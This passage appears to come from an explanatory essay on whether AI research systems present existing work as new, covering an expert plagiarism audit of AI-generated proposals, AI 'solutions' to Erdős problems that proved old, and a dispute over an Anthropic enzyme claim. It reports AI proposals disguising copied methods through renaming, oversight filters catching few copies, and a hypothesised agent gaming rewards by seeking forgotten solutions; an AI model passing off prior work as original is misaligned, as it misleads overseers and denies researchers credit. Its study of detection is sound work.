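Gupta and Pruthi wondered whether reviewers would reach the same verdict if they were looking for copying. They told 13 experts to presume that each document was plagiarised and to search for its source. The experts examined 50 documents:

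- 36 new proposals, which Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si's program and Claude 3.5 Sonnet;
- four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples of the program's work;
- ten papers published as examples by the developers of The AI Scientist, another automated research system.

The new proposals covered 12 topics in language processing, chosen to suit the experts. Each expert received five proposals on a familiar topic and picked three to investigate. Two experts examined the 14 published examples.

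The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the document's method matched, step by step, the method in one or two earlier papers. A 4 meant that a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both scores as plagiarism. They then emailed the people who wrote the earlier papers and adjusted the scores based on the replies.

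| Documents | Examined | Plagiarism confirmed by the source's authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New proposals | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Si's published examples | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| The AI Scientist's published examples | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| All | 50 | 12 | 24% |

Counting cases where the authors could not be reached, the total rises to 18 of the 50 documents, or 36%. The experts judged only two completely original. The published examples did worse than the new proposals, but there are too few to show that developers tend to showcase copied work.

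One of Si's examples was a proposal for measuring how uncertain a language model is about its answers. An expert traced it to a published paper, *Generating with Confidence*, whose authors agreed that the method was theirs. The proposal had renamed parts of the method, such as calling the paper's weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". Christiano described this kind of disguise, which changes an idea's wording but keeps its structure.

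Si's reviewers had not spotted the match. Gupta and Pruthi attribute this to the reviewers' task, since someone scoring novelty and feasibility isn't necessarily looking for a particular earlier paper. This explanation is plausible, and it is encouraging for oversight because changing an overseer's instructions is easier than finding a better overseer. But searching for copied work was slow, and it was done by specialists who each dealt with only a few documents in their own field.

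Telling people to presume guilt can also make them see copying that isn't there. In four cases, the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the expert's score by two points or more. Their replies are a useful check, although they may be quick to recognise their own ideas in other people's work. Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is probably higher than 24%, because the experts had limited time to search.

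A more serious limitation is that all 50 documents came from AI systems. Human researchers also unknowingly repeat earlier work, and we can't tell from this study how many human proposals would have failed the same search. We also can't tell from a match how the model arrived at the idea. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the renaming could be a learned way of disguising existing work, but a model might produce the same text if it had absorbed the method and described it in new words.

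### A filter that passed the copies

The plagiarism check mentioned earlier, which removed only about 1% of proposals, was part of Si's program. Out of 100 proposals, it would remove one and pass 99. If 19% of those 99 were copies, as the experts' results suggest, about 19 copies would get through. Even if the one it removed was also a copy, the check would catch only about one copy in 20.

That is a detection rate of at most 5%. In the earlier payoff example, the overseer had to catch a third of copies before copying stopped being worthwhile. The 5% estimate is rough because it depends on seven confirmed cases, but even if only a tenth of the passed proposals were copies, the rate would be no higher than 9%.

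The same method did much better in Gupta and Pruthi's controlled test on paraphrased papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51% of the copies when it had to search for the source and 89% when it was given the source. GPT-4o caught 69% and 89%. Most of the misses when searching therefore came from failing to find the paper. The gap between 51% and 5% suggests that deliberate paraphrases of a single paper don't represent well what a research system produces, although the experts may also have used a broader definition of copying than the program did.

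Other tools did no better on the real cases of confirmed plagiarism. The research tool OpenScholar suggested four or five related papers for each document, but the actual source was among them only once, and Turnitin found none of the sources.

The program generated hundreds of ideas on each topic, discarded near-duplicates, and ran a five-round tournament in which a language model compared the remaining proposals in pairs. The tournament selected proposals but didn't train the model that wrote them. A tournament can still favour copies for the reason Christiano gave. To find out whether this one did, researchers would have to check the losing proposals for plagiarism as well.

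Gupta and Pruthi also asked models to include citations, a simple version of the report that Christiano proposed. In the few cases they examined, the models typically cited a handful of well-known papers, which would not lead an overseer to an obscure source. These systems all date from 2024, and newer models with better search tools may cite more accurately.

### Open problems that someone had already solved

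In mathematics, an overseer with a proof checker such as Lean can be almost certain that a result is correct. But the checker doesn't compare the proof with earlier publications, so the overseer can't use it to tell whether the result is new or was already published in, say, 1981.

This difference came up when AI systems began working on the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed well over a thousand of them in scattered papers and letters. Since 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website that marks each as open or solved. "Open" roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one.

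In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that the site did not list as solved. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who describe the work in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), also used the model to find papers with significant partial results on ten other problems. Nobody was deceived, because the purpose was to find old solutions. The AI system was doing the overseer's job, finding witnesses that human searchers had missed.

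On Problem 397, by contrast, the system was trying to solve the problem. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro found a simple counterexample, and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, helped put the result into Lean. The mathematics was correct, but nothing in the Lean proof could have revealed that the question had already appeared in a 2012 test for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records.

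The fullest account of the problem comes from a Google DeepMind project. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running a research agent called Aletheia on every problem that Bloom's site still listed as open. The agent was built on the model Gemini Deep Think and included a verifier, which read each solution and rejected those that looked wrong. Human mathematicians then graded the rest.

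| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Solutions that the verifier thought might be correct | 212 |
| Solutions that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Of the 200 graded solutions, 137 were wrong, and another 50 answered a flawed or misread version of the problem, often a trivial one. Those failures had nothing to do with originality, but of the 13 remaining solutions, only four (31%) seemed to be new.

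In five of the other nine cases, Aletheia itself pointed out that a solution was already in the literature. In the remaining four, it worked out a solution and people later found an earlier one. So half of the eight full or partial solutions that Aletheia worked out itself were not new. An overseer that trusted both the proofs and the website's labels would have given all eight full marks for novelty.

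Feng and colleagues did not trust the labels, but their count of new results, once nine, still fell when they investigated the literature, again when they circulated the solutions among outside experts, and again after they published. Every reduction came from questions about earlier work, not mathematical errors. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, still gives an earlier count of five new solutions and eight old ones. Feng and colleagues describe their own classification as an upper bound on novelty.

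They found this the longest and hardest part of the project, harder than checking the proofs. Problem 1089 illustrates why. Its answer is an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised they had solved an Erdős problem. Searching for the problem by name would not have turned up the paper. Someone had to recognise that the remark settled the question, and confirming it was then easy.

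### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Feng and colleagues read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for the four rediscovered solutions and found no sign that it had taken them directly from the earlier publications. But they could not rule out that the model had absorbed the solutions in training, perhaps from a text that repeated them. They call this possibility subconscious plagiarism, the same idea that Judge Owen applied to George Harrison.

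Feng and colleagues offer an explanation that favours coincidence over copying. They think these problems remained open because they were obscure rather than hard, and that many of the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention if a person had found them. They also find it plausible that mathematicians discovered the four apparently new solutions long ago and never published them. If this explanation is right, a match is weak evidence of copying, as with the four-note sequence in *Granite Music*.

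A solution can be new in one respect and old in another. An AI solution to problem 281 turned out to duplicate a known result but reached it by a different route. The reverse also happens. Kevin Barreto, one of the researchers on the Gemini project, had earlier helped produce AI solutions to problems 205, 401, 728 and 729 that appeared to be the first, but he stresses that their arguments closely follow earlier human ones, several of them by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* makes the same observation about some of the Erdős solutions. Mathematicians routinely reuse techniques, which is not plagiarism as long as they give credit, but a user who wanted a new method would have been disappointed.

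Aletheia's best result was its solution to problem 1051. Feng and colleagues saw no earlier argument that had directly inspired it. They thought none of the four new solutions was enough for a paper by itself, but a later collaboration between people and AI extended the solution to 1051 into a research paper.

Aletheia's verifier judged whether solutions were correct, and the researchers report no reward for being first. The pressure to be first came from people. Problem 333 briefly attracted attention on social media as a success for GPT-5.2 Pro, although Aletheia had already found a solution in the literature. If developers rewarded an agent for each correct proof of a problem listed as open, the easiest strategy might be to look for problems whose solutions everyone had forgotten.

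These results come from a set of little-known problems around the start of 2026, so their rates shouldn't be applied to AI proofs of famous conjectures. Many mathematicians watch for solutions to famous problems, so a published one is unlikely to go unnoticed. Where few people are watching, as with the forgotten essay, a mistaken claim of novelty can last much longer.

### An enzyme system and an unpublished discovery

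The sources so far were all public, but in a dispute from September 2026 the earlier work was unpublished, so no literature search could have found it.

Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory on 23 September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026). About 950 agents running on its model Claude had spent some 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed such an enzyme in jumbo phages, very large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene was next to a long series of repeated DNA units. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as a similar oddity. Anthropic named the system ART and said Claude had found it with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

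Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised it. His team had first found the enzymes in 2022 and called them "jumbotrons", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). He said they had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had published none of this, but had shared it with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), republished from The New York Times, brought the overlap to wide attention.

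Mestre was worried that Anthropic had used his team's information to train later versions of Claude. He told the Turkish news agency Anadolu, in an interview published in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), that Claude could also use extensions to reach parts of his working environment, including project files on Google Drive and messages on Slack. He said the two findings involve the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar families of proteins.

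Mestre told Anadolu that he couldn't say for certain whether Claude had used his work. Sabah's headline refers to a stolen discovery, which goes further than anything it quotes him as saying. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story by Hunt (2026), reported that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

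Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Its technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), says the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising that the repeats were unusual. The report traces this recognition to internal signals in the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA in general.

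If this account is right, Claude didn't need the Copenhagen work to notice the repeats. The transcripts can't entirely rule out a subtler influence, such as training that made the model more likely to find this system interesting, just as Aletheia's logs couldn't rule out a remembered solution. But nobody has produced evidence of one.

The close match between the findings doesn't settle whether Claude learned of the system from Mestre's team either. Two groups that carefully examine the same viruses should find the same genes, whereas two critics would be unlikely to write the same page independently. The overlap Mestre points to is therefore good evidence that his team had already found the system, but only weak evidence that Claude learned of it from them.

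### Was the enzyme system new?

Whether the repeats were new depends on what belongs in the library of prior work. If it includes unpublished discoveries, the Copenhagen team's account would mean that the repeats were not new, but if it includes only published work, Anthropic may still have been first. Scientists usually give credit for publishing, and a user who wants to learn something that isn't in the literature would have got it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many researchers knew about these systems. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme, so its claim was about the surrounding system.

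Some biologists objected to the word "discovery" for a different reason. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article in which critics argue that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic doesn't yet know what ART does. But Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT who reviewed the report before publication, called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

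People also dispute how much of the work Claude did alone. According to Anthropic's announcement, its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report says that the agents first searched without human intervention, and that the authors then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude was mostly, though not entirely, responsible for finding the system. Mestre told Anadolu that the agents had a narrow biological question and a dataset that experts had already processed. He would call the result AI-assisted science, not an autonomous discovery, even if Claude had reached it without any help from his work.

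This case has the clearest request for novelty of them all, because the agents were told to look for new and interesting examples of the enzymes. But that was an instruction, not a training reward, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agents had learned to pass off other people's findings as their own. The case resembles Christiano's example in the position of the judges. Anthropic's scientists and outside reviewers could assess the DNA evidence, but however skilled they were, they could not have known what was in an unpublished manuscript in Copenhagen. They learned of it only because Mestre saw the announcement and came forward.

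To establish whether Claude drew on Mestre's work, someone would need both his team's unpublished files, which Mestre has, and the record of Claude's training data, which Anthropic has. Mestre has since stopped using Claude and has called for AI companies to obtain explicit consent, to separate the data a model reads while working from the data it learns from, and to let researchers audit which connected services an agent can open. Such an audit trail would protect researchers whose work a model had learned from. It would also help a company whose model had made an independent discovery, because the company can currently offer outsiders little evidence beyond its own assurances and transcripts.
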